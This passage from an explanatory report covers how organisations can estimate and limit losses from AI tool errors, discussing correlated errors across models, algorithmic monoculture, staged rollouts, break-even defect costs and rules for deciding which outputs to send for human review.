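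### Where shared errors come from

When every team uses the same model, it can misread the refund policy in every reply that mentions refunds. An update can introduce such a fault overnight. Hatmi compares this with a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5.4 billion. Shared source documents can also spread an error across teams that use different models, because every model will repeat an outdated policy.

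Users can also make their errors more alike by deferring to the same tool. Ten employees who might make different mistakes working alone will all make the same one if they accept the same wrong suggestion. There is little evidence that this already happens outside experiments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. After allowing for movement towards the true outcome, it found no significant shift towards AI models' forecasts. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users, who forecast better than the models, had little reason to follow them.

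Correlation leaves the expected loss unchanged only if the loss from each error does not depend on how many others occur. A regulator who would ignore one mistake may take notice of a thousand identical ones. But staff may also notice a repeated mistake sooner and correct every case together. Impact (L) can therefore rise or fall when errors are shared.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

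Using several models reduces shared errors only if the models fail on different cases. In the conference paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

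The 60% in this paper is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Hatmi cites it as the share of all their errors that leading models have in common, which can be much lower. If two models each failed independently on 10% of questions, both would fail on 1% of questions. If they gave the same answer on 60% of those, they would share only 6% of their errors.

Some of the agreement may also come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven of these questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

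Letting models vote may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but weak models can also outvote a strong one. When Chen tested models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from the same model and 0.42 for answers from different models.

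Voting among models cannot give the right answer when every model is wrong. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models that Chen tested failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, though the size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number. Every multiple-choice science question was answered correctly by at least one model, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together in drafting and other open-ended work.

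Choosing different vendors is a crude way to find models that fail differently. In the preprint *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) instead measured how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' ordinary answers. Among 38 models, the pairs with the least shared structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong test answers as the pairs with the most. They did not test whether choosing such pairs makes a combined system more reliable.

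The correlation of 0.77 Spiro found between three older models' forecasting errors needs more caution, because some of it reflects events that nobody could predict well. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 0 or 1. On this measure, two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on the outcome, which is the same for both.

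### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Shared errors can also affect the average quality of decisions when organisations compete. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

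If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm to hire has to take the second name on the shared list. With its own evaluator, it would often get its first choice. Under many plausible assumptions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name. An independent ranking is therefore valuable in itself, and a small gain in accuracy may not outweigh that value.

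Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two such conditions, there is always an algorithm that is better than the human evaluators and that both firms would choose to use, even though their hires would be better on average if neither used it. This happens without a crisis or faulty update. The result does not cover every better algorithm, because a nearly perfect one would lead both firms to the best candidates.

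Later theoretical work disputes how serious this is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the shared tool. In its simulations, firms sharing a tool that combined several algorithms did slightly better than firms using different algorithms, and firms sharing a single algorithm did worst.

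For a company using AI to draft letters, Kleinberg and Raghavan's result matters less than the variance formula, because the result concerns firms competing to hire the same person, and customers don't compete for correct refunds.

### "The Flattening"

Hatmi combines shared errors with rare crises in "The Flattening", a simulation written for a student risk prize. It models an organisation of 200 employees who differ in skill and in how readily they follow AI advice. In 92% of quarters, conditions are normal and the AI handles most tasks well. The other 8% are crises, in which the AI becomes less reliable just as an outside shock hits.

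Errors within a quarter follow a single-factor model, which banks use to estimate how many loans will default together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) writes out the same model for language-model errors. Each decision has a hidden score

Z = √r × U + √(1 − r) × ξ

where U is a random factor shared by all decisions, ξ is random variation specific to one decision, and r sets the weight of the shared factor. An error occurs when Z crosses a threshold. For loans, U represents the state of the economy. Here it represents conditions that affect everyone's decisions in the same quarter. The value of r is not the ρ of the variance formula. In Chen's mathematics data, a correlation of 0.78 between hidden scores corresponded to one of 0.53 between actual errors.

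Unmanaged AI adoption lowered average errors by 38% compared with an organisation without AI, but raised the 99th-percentile quarterly loss by 56%. Only one quarter in a hundred has a loss above the 99th percentile.

The increase depends heavily on how often crises occur. Losses in the simulation stay below 600 units in normal quarters and exceed 1,100 in crises. Because 8% of quarters are crises, the 99th percentile loss, 1,714 units, falls in a crisis quarter. If crises made up less than 1% of quarters, the 99th percentile would fall in a normal quarter, in which AI reduces errors, so the reported worst case might improve. Hatmi based the 8% on how often IT projects fail catastrophically, which is a rate per project, not per quarter.

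A second important assumption is that the AI weakens and the shock hits at the same time. If each happened independently in 8% of quarters, they would coincide in only 0.64%. The simulation also assumes, based partly on Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, that most employees keep following the AI when it is wrong. The share who do rises from 69% to 80% over 20 quarters as employees become more alike.

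Correlation between errors seems to matter less in the simulation than the essay's argument would lead readers to expect. Hatmi estimates that spreading AI work across several vendors, which lowers the simulation's concentration setting from 0.90 to 0.30, would cut worst-case losses by about 15%, leaving them about a third higher than without AI. The real effect could be smaller, since AI models from different vendors share some of their mistakes. Hatmi also specifies that different models must handle different layers of the work, because a second contract for the same central process would change little.

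Asking employees to record their own judgment before they consult the AI has a larger estimated effect. For this comparison, Hatmi multiplies worst-case losses by the speed of work. The result falls from 94% above the level without AI to 39% above it, a reduction of 28%, although the essay gives 36%. Part of the reduction comes from employees doing 12% less work, and excluding that, worst-case losses fall by about 19%. This step helps less where employees are less skilled, because their own judgment may be worse than the AI's even on tasks the AI handles badly.

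Hatmi calls the simulation a stress test rather than a forecast. Two versions of the code agreed to within 2%, which makes a programming mistake less likely but does not test the assumptions. The link between a varied workforce and varied errors is an inference from laboratory experiments.

### Simulating total losses

The Monte Carlo method used in the worked example can also estimate how much losses vary from month to month. For each simulated month, the computer first draws the conditions that all decisions share, such as whether an update is faulty. It then draws the number of errors under those conditions and the number that escape, draws a cost for each escaped error, and adds up the costs. Skipping the first step and drawing each error separately would mean assuming that errors are independent.

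Suppose the customer-service company's error rate is 3% in 98% of months and 53% in the other 2%, when an update goes wrong. The average is still 4%. If acceptance stays at 65% and an escaped error costs £40 on average, a normal month costs about £78,000 and a bad month about £1,378,000. The expected monthly loss is still £104,000.

Banks often describe such a distribution by its value at risk, the amount that losses have a given probability of not exceeding. At 95%, the company's value at risk is about £78,000, because the bad months make up less than 5% of all months. At 99%, it is about £1.38 million. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of months, is about £598,000 because it includes the bad months that the 95% value at risk leaves out.

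Simulating more months would make these figures more stable but not more accurate. The acceptance rate might fall in a month when half the drafts are visibly wrong, or rise if staff check the drafts against the same outdated policy.

### Borrowing loss distributions

Few organisations have enough records of AI failures to know how often a bad month occurs. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes using a distribution from a similar process until better data exist. For an AI-guided warehouse robot, an analyst could start with the picking times of older automated systems, add a small chance of an extreme delay, and refit the distribution as records accumulate.

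Perrier illustrates this with two simulations of a hypothetical business that forecasts demand, picks goods and delivers them. The first links the three stages with a copula, a function that lets separate distributions vary together. The second uses a Markov chain, in which the system moves at random between normal operation, minor failure and major failure.

| | Copula, no AI | Copula, all stages AI | Markov chain, no AI | Markov chain, all stages AI |
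|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 13.0 | 11.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Value at risk (95%) | 42.8 | 30.6 | 91.4 | 166.6 |
| Expected shortfall (95%) | 50.5 | 63.1 | 129.8 | 210.8 |

In the copula simulation, the AI version looks safer by value at risk but more dangerous by expected shortfall. The shortfall is larger because Perrier assumed rare extreme failures, so it is not evidence about AI.

Some of Perrier's inputs don't work as intended. The "extreme" forecasting errors average only 3.7 percentage points, while ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The copula totals also appear to add a forecasting error, measured in per cent, to two durations, so a negative forecasting error can cancel out a slow delivery.

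### What would validate a borrowed distribution

A loss distribution borrowed from another process is more credible if both processes fail for similar reasons and have similar checks. Loss data from old picking machines may be useful for predicting losses from jammed conveyor belts, but less so for losses from a robot that misidentifies a new product. The analyst should choose the distribution before seeing the AI tool's losses, then compare its predictions with losses that weren't used to fit it.

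Perrier suggests standard goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the observed values with the assumed distribution. But a good fit to ordinary cases is weak evidence that the distribution is accurate for extreme ones. If 2% of cases are extreme, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none.

The company can also count how often monthly losses exceed the predicted value at risk. At the 95% level, this should happen in about one month in 20. But even if the true rate were twice as high, the company would have a 29% chance of seeing at most one such month in two years. Crisis estimates are even harder to check. Ruling out Hatmi's 8% at the usual 95% confidence level would take 36 quarters (nine years) without a crisis, and the tool would change many times in that period.

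Pooling loss records from several organisations would provide more data, as long as the analyst doesn't count one failure at a shared vendor as many independent failures. The analyst also has to check how strongly losses are correlated. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI risk estimates tend to overlook this. A company can test part of this directly by planting the same outdated refund policy in several drafts.

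## Using the model to decide on a rollout

An organisation that has estimated its average and extreme losses can use them to decide who should have the tool and for what work. It should decide separately for each class of use, and deploy the tool where

value of time and quality gained > cost of checking + added expected loss

as long as extreme losses also stay within a limit it has set in advance. The added expected loss is the loss beyond the baseline. Licence fees belong on the right-hand side too.

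The table applies this rule to the company with 95,000 routine and 5,000 high-stakes outputs a month. Staff time costs £24 an hour. The tool saves three minutes on a routine reply and 30 minutes on a high-stakes decision, after subtracting the time spent checking. These savings and the baseline losses are invented.

| | Routine | High-stakes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved, after checking | £114,000 | £60,000 | £174,000 |
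| Expected loss with the tool | £11,400 | £200,000 | £211,400 |
| Baseline loss | £9,500 | £125,000 | £134,500 |
| Added expected loss | £1,900 | £75,000 | £76,900 |
| Net benefit a month | £112,100 | −£15,000 | £97,100 |

A company that looked only at the last column would deploy the tool for everything and give up £15,000 a month.

The time savings in the table already allow for checking, so subtracting the cost of checking would count it twice. Fewer mistakes already reduce the expected loss, so quality gained covers only other improvements, such as clearer letters.

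The loss limit can rule out a tool that is profitable on average. With a faulty update in one month out of fifty, the customer-service company had a 99% value at risk of about £1.38 million. That would exceed a limit of £1 million a month, however much time the tool saved.

### Risk appetite

The limit depends on the organisation's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to take for a benefit. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies, recommends setting the appetite for the whole organisation if possible and having the departmental board sign it off, because otherwise each project team would choose its own limit. The toolkit calls setting the appetite the most challenging part of managing risk.

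It describes five levels of risk appetite (averse, minimal, cautious, open and eager) for each of nine kinds of risk. A department can therefore be open to financial losses but averse to injuries, which fits the idea of a separate limit for each type of harm.

The levels are too vague to use as limits, though. For harm to people, a minimal appetite allows projects with a "low chance" of harm and a cautious one allows projects with "little chance". A team could not tell from either phrase whether one injury in 10,000 outputs is acceptable.

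The toolkit's impact scale is more useful because it includes amounts of money. On this scale, a loss below £10,000 is negligible, one between £50,000 and £200,000 is moderate, and one above £1 million is catastrophic. An organisation could adopt one of these amounts as a limit, but it would have to specify a period, such as a day or a year.

Teams then multiply a likelihood score by an impact score, each from 1 to 5, which causes the same problem as the risk priority number. A 3% chance of losing £10 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a 90% chance of losing £40,000 scores 5 × 2 = 10. The second risk scores twice as high, but its expected loss is £36,000, compared with £300,000 for the first.

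### The break-even defect cost

Often the hardest number to estimate is what an escaped error costs. Lijo proposes working out how high that cost would have to be to change the decision. The break-even defect cost is

λ* = minutes saved per task / added escaped errors per task

Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks than people working without it. Then the break-even value λ* is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes. The tool saves time overall if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with, and a manager may be able to judge that without knowing the exact time.

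Both inputs come from comparing a group that works with the tool and a group that works without it, so the calculation needs no estimates of p, u or d. The time measured has to include prompting, checking and repairs. An auditor also has to check the finished work of both groups without knowing which group produced it.

If the tool saves time and adds no errors, it is worth using however large the loss from an error. If it takes longer but prevents errors, it is worth using only when the loss from an error exceeds the break-even value, λ*. Lijo cites a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher for their reasoning. λ* can't be calculated for that trial because it reported a quality score, not an error rate.

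The estimate of λ* can be very uncertain when the tool adds few errors. Suppose auditors find errors in 2% of 1,000 tasks done by hand and 5% of 1,000 done with the tool. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so λ* could be from 390 to 1,290 minutes. With 200 tasks in each group, the interval would include zero and λ* would have no upper limit.

Using the ratio also means assuming that errors made with the tool do as much harm as errors made by hand. Errors made with the tool may do more harm if they are harder to find later.

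### Consultants on a task GPT-4 handled badly

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 758 management consultants from Boston Consulting Group. On 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it worked about 25% faster and produced better work.

Other consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, a case the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. The break-even defect costs in the table are based on these consultants' accuracy and times, which over-trust could explain.

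| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 37.7 min | 30.9 min | 26.2 min |
| Minutes saved per task | – | 6.8 | 11.5 |
| Added wrong answers per 100 tasks | – | 13.9 | 24.5 |
| Break-even defect cost (λ*) | – | 49 min | 47 min |

GPT-4 was worth using on this task only if someone could find and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes, not much longer than the whole task took by hand. Few companies could reverse an investment in the wrong brand that quickly.

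The figure for GPT-4 alone may be too high. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also give estimates that adjust for each consultant's performance on an earlier, similar task. In these estimates, GPT-4 alone saved 4.7 minutes and added 14.5 wrong answers per hundred, so λ* falls to about 32 minutes. The figure for the group with the overview hardly changes.

Wrong answers written with GPT-4 may also have been harder to catch. Graders who were not told the right answer scored the reasoning in each recommendation from 1 to 10. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3, and those with GPT-4 averaged about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher.

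This calculation is based on an old AI model. The working paper came out in September 2023, two and a half years before the journal published it, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). A current model might solve the case easily, so 48 minutes is not an estimate for today's tools. An organisation can repeat the calculation with its own tool and difficult cases.

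### How review limits the time saved

A company that reviews every output can't save the time the review takes, however good the tool becomes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on real work from 44 occupations, reports that on 220 of the tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. Even if a perfect model answered instantly, reviewing everything would still take 109 minutes a task, so the speed-up cannot exceed 404/109, or about 3.7 times.

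The actual gain is smaller, because experts have to redo the work they reject. If an expert tries the model once and otherwise does the task by hand, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, H is the time by hand, and w is the share of outputs the expert accepts. Patwardhan and colleagues set w to the share of outputs that graders preferred to a human expert's. For GPT-5 that was 39%, and the expected time was about 360 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times. GPT-5 alone was about 90 times as fast as the expert. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so trying it first would have made the expert slower than working without AI.

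Trying the model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% with GPT-5's working time. The software developer Glyph (2025) arrives at the same threshold in the blog post *The Futzing Fraction*. Glyph adds the time for writing a prompt, waiting and checking to the price of the tool converted into time, then divides the total by the success rate times the time by hand. A result above 1 means the tool wastes time. For a task that takes 45 minutes by hand, with 11 minutes of prompting, waiting and checking per attempt, the result is 0.49 if the tool succeeds on half its attempts and 1.22 if it succeeds on one in five.

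Glyph warns that people guess these inputs badly. They remember a prompt that saved four hours better than the many that wasted ten minutes, so they overestimate the success rate and forget how long they spent checking. A company should therefore record the time during a trial instead of asking users to recall it afterwards.

The 109 minutes may overstate normal review time, because it measures the first time graders compared work on a given task, and a supervisor who knows the job could be faster. If review took 50 minutes, the maximum speed-up would be about eight times. Later models would win more often than GPT-5, which would bring the speed-up closer to the maximum but not raise the maximum itself.

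Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs, or nearly 2% of all its outputs, to be catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If reviewers missed a fifth of these, between three and four per thousand tasks would go undetected. A single try saves 44 minutes a task, so even if no other errors got through, the time saved would outweigh the harm only if each catastrophic error did harm equivalent to less than about 200 hours of work.

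### A staged rollout

When an organisation is unsure of its error rate, it can limit how many outputs people act on until it knows more. Suppose the customer-service company audits 100 drafts before the rollout and finds one error. The upper 95% limit on p is then just under 5%. Seeding has shown that staff send 65% of wrong drafts, an escaped error costs £40, and the company is willing to lose £10,000 during the first stage. At an error rate of 5%, the expected loss per draft is

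5% × 65% × £40 = £1.30

so the first stage can cover £10,000/£1.30, or about 7,700 drafts. That is less than 8% of a month's work, and the company could give the tool to one employee in thirteen for a month. Without a seeding result it should assume that staff send every wrong draft, which would reduce the first stage to 5,000.

During the stage, auditors check a random 400 of the drafts. The number of errors they find determines the size of the next stage.

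| Errors in 400 drafts | Upper 95% limit on p | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 24,000 drafts |
| 8 | 3.6% | 10,700 drafts |
| 16 | 6.0% | 6,400 drafts |
| 30 | 10.0% | None |

If the company finds 30 errors, it should stop, because even the lower 95% limit, about 5.5%, is above the rate it assumed. It should write down such a threshold before the stage begins, before anyone has a reason to argue for a more lenient one. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* similarly recommends acceptable limits for performance, alerts when live results differ from earlier tests, and incident thresholds for switching the system off.

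The company also has to repeat the seeding. If staff come to trust the tool and send 86% of wrong drafts, the next stage after eight errors should cover 8,100 drafts instead of 10,700. The company should also wait long enough for costs to appear, since a customer may not complain about a wrong refund for months.

The £10,000 limit applies to the expected loss, so the actual loss could be higher. In the earlier sample of 40 escaped errors, two cost £700 each and most cost nothing. If costs vary that much, a stage with an expected loss of £10,000 has a standard deviation of about £2,500, even when the errors are unrelated. To be 95% sure of staying below £10,000 at an error rate of 5%, the company would have to reduce the first stage to about 5,100 drafts.

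A tool that is wrong 4% of the time could never progress beyond about 9,600 drafts under the £10,000 limit, however many audits the company ran, because each draft costs £1.04 on average. That limit is what the company will accept in losses while evaluating the tool, and full use needs a different one. Writing the first 7,700 replies by hand would have led to losses of about £7,400, so the tool adds at most £2,600. A company that limits added loss instead of total loss can expand use much faster, provided it has measured its losses from handwritten replies.

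### When an organisation can stop reviewing

Since review limits the gain, an organisation may eventually want to stop reviewing some outputs. In Lijo's example of an error that takes ten hours to fix, checking takes more time than it saves below a break-even error rate (p†) of about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that its tool is below that rate, the organisation needs roughly 3/p† audited outputs with no errors, by the rule of three (352 by the exact formula). The number rises with the time needed to fix an escaped error, to about 3,600 if that takes a hundred hours.

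Auditors can also miss errors. If they notice only 70% of them, they need about 500 clean audits to support the same claim.

A good tool can easily fail this test. A tool with an error rate of 0.2%, less than a quarter of the break-even rate, would have only a 49% chance of passing 352 audits without an error. An organisation that expects an occasional error could plan to audit about 560 drafts and allow one error, which the same tool would pass 69% of the time. The organisation must choose the plan beforehand, because extending the audit only after finding an error would give a tool that was not good enough a second chance to pass.

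In Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers, the AI drafter made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. With the costs in the reviewer's prompt, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and about 67 audits that found no errors would have been enough to justify skipping it. Reviewing every brief brought no benefit. Using the cheaper model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the reviewer's model write the briefs alone, and neither approach let through any errors. However, the 140 briefs covered only 20 sets of company filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would be.

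### Unrepresentative pilots

All these calculations assume that later users and tasks resemble those in the audit. Pilots often begin with volunteers, who tend to be keen on the tool, good at using it, and free to choose work that suits it. They also know that managers are watching. When the rest of the staff get the tool, the error rate and the unchecked share may both rise.

There is some evidence that how people describe a task affects how well a model does it. Patwardhan and colleagues cut their test prompts to less than half their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A pilot with carefully prepared requests will therefore underestimate the error rate for hurried ones.

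Experienced volunteers can also make errors look less serious than they are. Glyph describes a junior engineer who cannot tell that an answer is wrong, builds on it, and later needs a senior colleague to fix the result. A pilot among senior engineers would not measure this extra work.

If the pilot's mix of tasks differs from the company's usual mix in a known way, the company can correct for it by weighting the error rate for each type of task by that type's real volume. Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones. A pilot with 10% hard requests would have an error rate of 1.9%, but if 40% of the company's real requests are hard, the rate in real use will be 4.6%.

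This correction fails when nobody knows which requests are hard. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that an AI model can do one task well and another badly even when the two seem equally difficult to people. A class called "market analysis" might contain both kinds of task, and a pilot could include only those the AI model does well.

Choosing pilot users at random from all staff and sampling from all their work remove much of the bias. Staff who were not chosen can be the comparison group for λ*. Random selection does not correct for changes over time. For example, people may check less after a year than in their first month.

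Staging limits the damage from an unrepresentative pilot but does not prevent it. Suppose a pilot with two errors in 400 drafts allows the company to expand to 24,000 drafts, but the new users' error rate turns out to be 5%. The expected loss is then about £31,000, three times the limit. If a company has reason to think the new users or tasks differ from those in the pilot, it should give them their own first stage of 7,700 drafts.

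## Choosing controls by the term they change

A staged rollout limits what an organisation can lose while it learns how its tool performs. If the expected loss is still too high, the organisation can add controls, which are measures that reduce it. Most controls mainly change one term of the model, so the organisation can estimate what each control is worth before paying for it.

| Term | Controls | What can go wrong |
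|---|---|---|
| Volume (N) | Withhold the tool from tasks it does badly, or cap the number of outputs | Staff use an unapproved tool instead |
| Error rate (p) | Buy a better model, supply tested prompts, or let the tool decline when it is unsure | Staff check less because they see fewer errors |
| Unchecked share (u) | Prompt staff to check, and protect time for review | Staff tick the box without checking |
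| Detection probability (d) | Link each claim to its source, run automatic tests, and choose reviewers who know the subject | Reviewers check what the links cover and miss omissions |
| Impact (L) | Delay payments, make actions reversible, and cap the sums involved | Staff rely on someone correcting the error later |

Using several vendors is not in the table because it mainly affects how errors cluster, not the average loss.

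An organisation can also combine controls according to the stakes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece without new data, recommends that AI agents carry out low-risk actions automatically, that a person confirm medium-risk actions after seeing the evidence for them, and that high-risk actions require independent verification.

### Loss avoided per pound

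The customer-service company loses £104,000 a month, with u at 50%, d at 70% and L at £40. Suppose it is considering two controls. Linking each draft to the order record would raise d to 85%. Holding refunds for one day would halve the direct losses from overpayment, lowering L to £34. The costs are invented.

| | Source links | Hold on refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss with the control | £92,000 | £88,400 |
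| Loss avoided | £12,000 | £15,600 |
| Cost of the control | £3,000 | £6,000 |
| Loss avoided per pound | £4.00 | £2.60 |
| Net saving | £9,000 | £9,600 |

The links avoid more loss per pound, but the hold saves more overall. Loss avoided per pound is the better guide when the budget is fixed and the company has many controls to choose from. If the company can adopt only one of these two and can afford either, it should choose the hold.

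It should adopt both. With the links in place, there are fewer errors whose cost the hold can reduce, so it avoids £13,800 in losses instead of £15,600. That is still more than the £6,000 the hold costs.

Controls on u and d reinforce each other instead. Halving the unchecked share to 25% would avoid £28,000 on its own and £46,000 together with the links. The combined figure is £6,000 more than the sum of the two separate savings, because easier detection helps only with drafts that somebody checks.

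Restricting use also has a cost, because the company loses the time the tool would have saved. In the earlier rollout example, withdrawing the tool from high-stakes decisions avoids £75,000 of added loss but gives up £60,000 of staff time. That is only £1.25 of loss avoided for each pound given up, so a cheaper control that made those decisions safer could easily be the better choice.

### When to send an output to review

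Reviewing every output often costs more than it saves. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for choosing which outputs to review. This theoretical paper, by a single independent author, concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements.

Suppose that one particular output contains an error with probability p. If someone uses it without review, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs c and leaves an error with probability r, so the expected loss is c + r × L. Review is cheaper if

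p × L > c + r × L

Dividing by L gives the threshold:

p > r + c/L

Suppose a review costs £4 and leaves an error in 1% of outputs, and an error costs £200. The threshold for review is then a 3% chance of error, which is the 1% that remains after review plus the 2% from dividing £4 by £200. An output with a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of £10 without review and £6 with it, including the cost of the review. An output with a 2% chance has an expected loss of £4 without review and £6 with it, so the company should let it through unreviewed.

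The threshold depends heavily on the stakes. With the same reviewers, it would be 81% for routine replies, where an error costs £5, and 1.4% for high-stakes decisions, where an error costs £1,000. A company that used one threshold for both would waste reviews on the routine replies or let through too many errors in the high-stakes decisions.

Lonkar treats r as the same for every output, which is unrealistic far from the threshold. For an output with a 30% chance of error, reviewers would have to catch 97% of errors to bring that chance down to 1%. If they instead catch a fixed share d of errors, review is worthwhile when p is above c/(d × L). With d at 70%, that is about 2.9%, so the two versions give nearly the same threshold here.

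The rule descends from the reject rule that the engineer C. K. Chow published in 1970 in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Chow considered a machine that sorts patterns into categories and may decline to classify one. If a correct classification costs nothing, the machine should decline whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. This ratio is c/L, the threshold for a reviewer who never leaves a mistake, whereas Lonkar's r allows for human error.

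### When the tool's confidence is wrong

To apply the rule, an organisation needs an error probability for each output, but it usually has only a confidence score from the tool. A score is calibrated if, for example, 95% of the outputs scored at 95% are correct.

Suppose the tool reports 99% confidence in a group of 10,000 outputs, but only 95% of them are correct. The reported error probability of 1% is below the 3% threshold, so nobody reviews them. At the true error rate of 5%, each output should have been reviewed, and skipping the review loses £4 per output, or £40,000 in total. Too little confidence also wastes money. If the tool reports 95% for outputs that are 99% correct, each unnecessary review loses £4.

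Confidence also has to apply to the whole decision. As with claims in a briefing, an invoice with 20 fields is more likely to contain an error than any single field is. Lonkar gives the example of a payment that the software reads correctly but puts in the wrong column, so a debit becomes a credit. That mistake can occur even when confidence in every digit is high.

An organisation can correct a miscalibrated score by grouping past outputs by claimed confidence and counting the errors in each group. It should then test the threshold on different outputs, because the threshold may otherwise fit chance patterns in one sample.

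### Reviewing a fixed share of outputs

Calibration matters less if the organisation has a fixed amount of review time, because only the order of the outputs matters when it reviews those with the lowest confidence first and stops when the time runs out. If the cost of an error varies, it should rank the outputs by p × L. A 5% chance of a £1,000 error should be reviewed before a 20% chance of a £5 one.

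Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, a paper accepted for an IEEE conference, give an exact formula for what remains. Suppose reviewers receive a share b of the outputs, and these contain a share R of all the errors. The error rate among the unreviewed outputs is then

p(1 − R)/(1 − b)

The residual-risk identity follows from counting errors. Of 100,000 drafts with a 4% error rate, 4,000 are wrong. If the company sends 5% of the drafts to reviewers (b) and these include 30% of the errors (R), 2,800 errors remain in the 95,000 unreviewed drafts, a rate of 2.9%. If the company selected drafts at random, R would equal b on average, and the rate would stay at 4%. The same formula applies to a tool that declines to answer some requests. If it declines the 10% on which its confidence is lowest, and it would have made 40% of its errors on them, its error rate on the rest falls from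 4% to 2.7%.

R is the share of errors that reach a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer corrects them. If nobody else checks the drafts, R equals 1 − u, and acceptance is 1 − R × d. With R at 30% and d at 70%, acceptance is 79%, so 3,160 errors escape, including 360 that reached a reviewer who missed them.

Gulati and Wunder tested two ways of ranking answers by three small open AI models on two sets of mathematics problems. One used the probability the model gave to the word "yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. The other used a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict errors from the AI model's internal activity. With 5% of the answers sent for review, the probe's selection included 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the first method's, with a median gain of 7.4 points. In the company's example, a gain of 7.4 points would mean that reviewers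 see about 300 more wrong drafts each month.

A buyer who compared only AUROC, the usual summary score for such rankings, could miss this difference. Gulati and Wunder prove that AUROC averages R over every possible review budget, including ones no company would choose. On one model and problem set, the AUROC scores did not clearly differ, yet the probe found 9.3 points more of the errors at a 5% budget. But probes need answers that have already been marked and access to the model's internals, which many commercial vendors don't give. They also ranked errors less well when trained on one problem set and used on the other.

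### Selective auditing

An organisation may prefer to hold the share of errors that escape review at a set level and let the number of reviews vary. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does this as decisions arrive one at a time.

An auditor reviews every decision whose confidence is below a threshold, and a random few of the others as spot checks. Each time the auditor finds an error, the threshold changes by

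η(1 − π − α)/π

where α is the target share of errors that go unaudited, π is the probability that the auditor would review that decision, and η is a step size that the organisation chooses.

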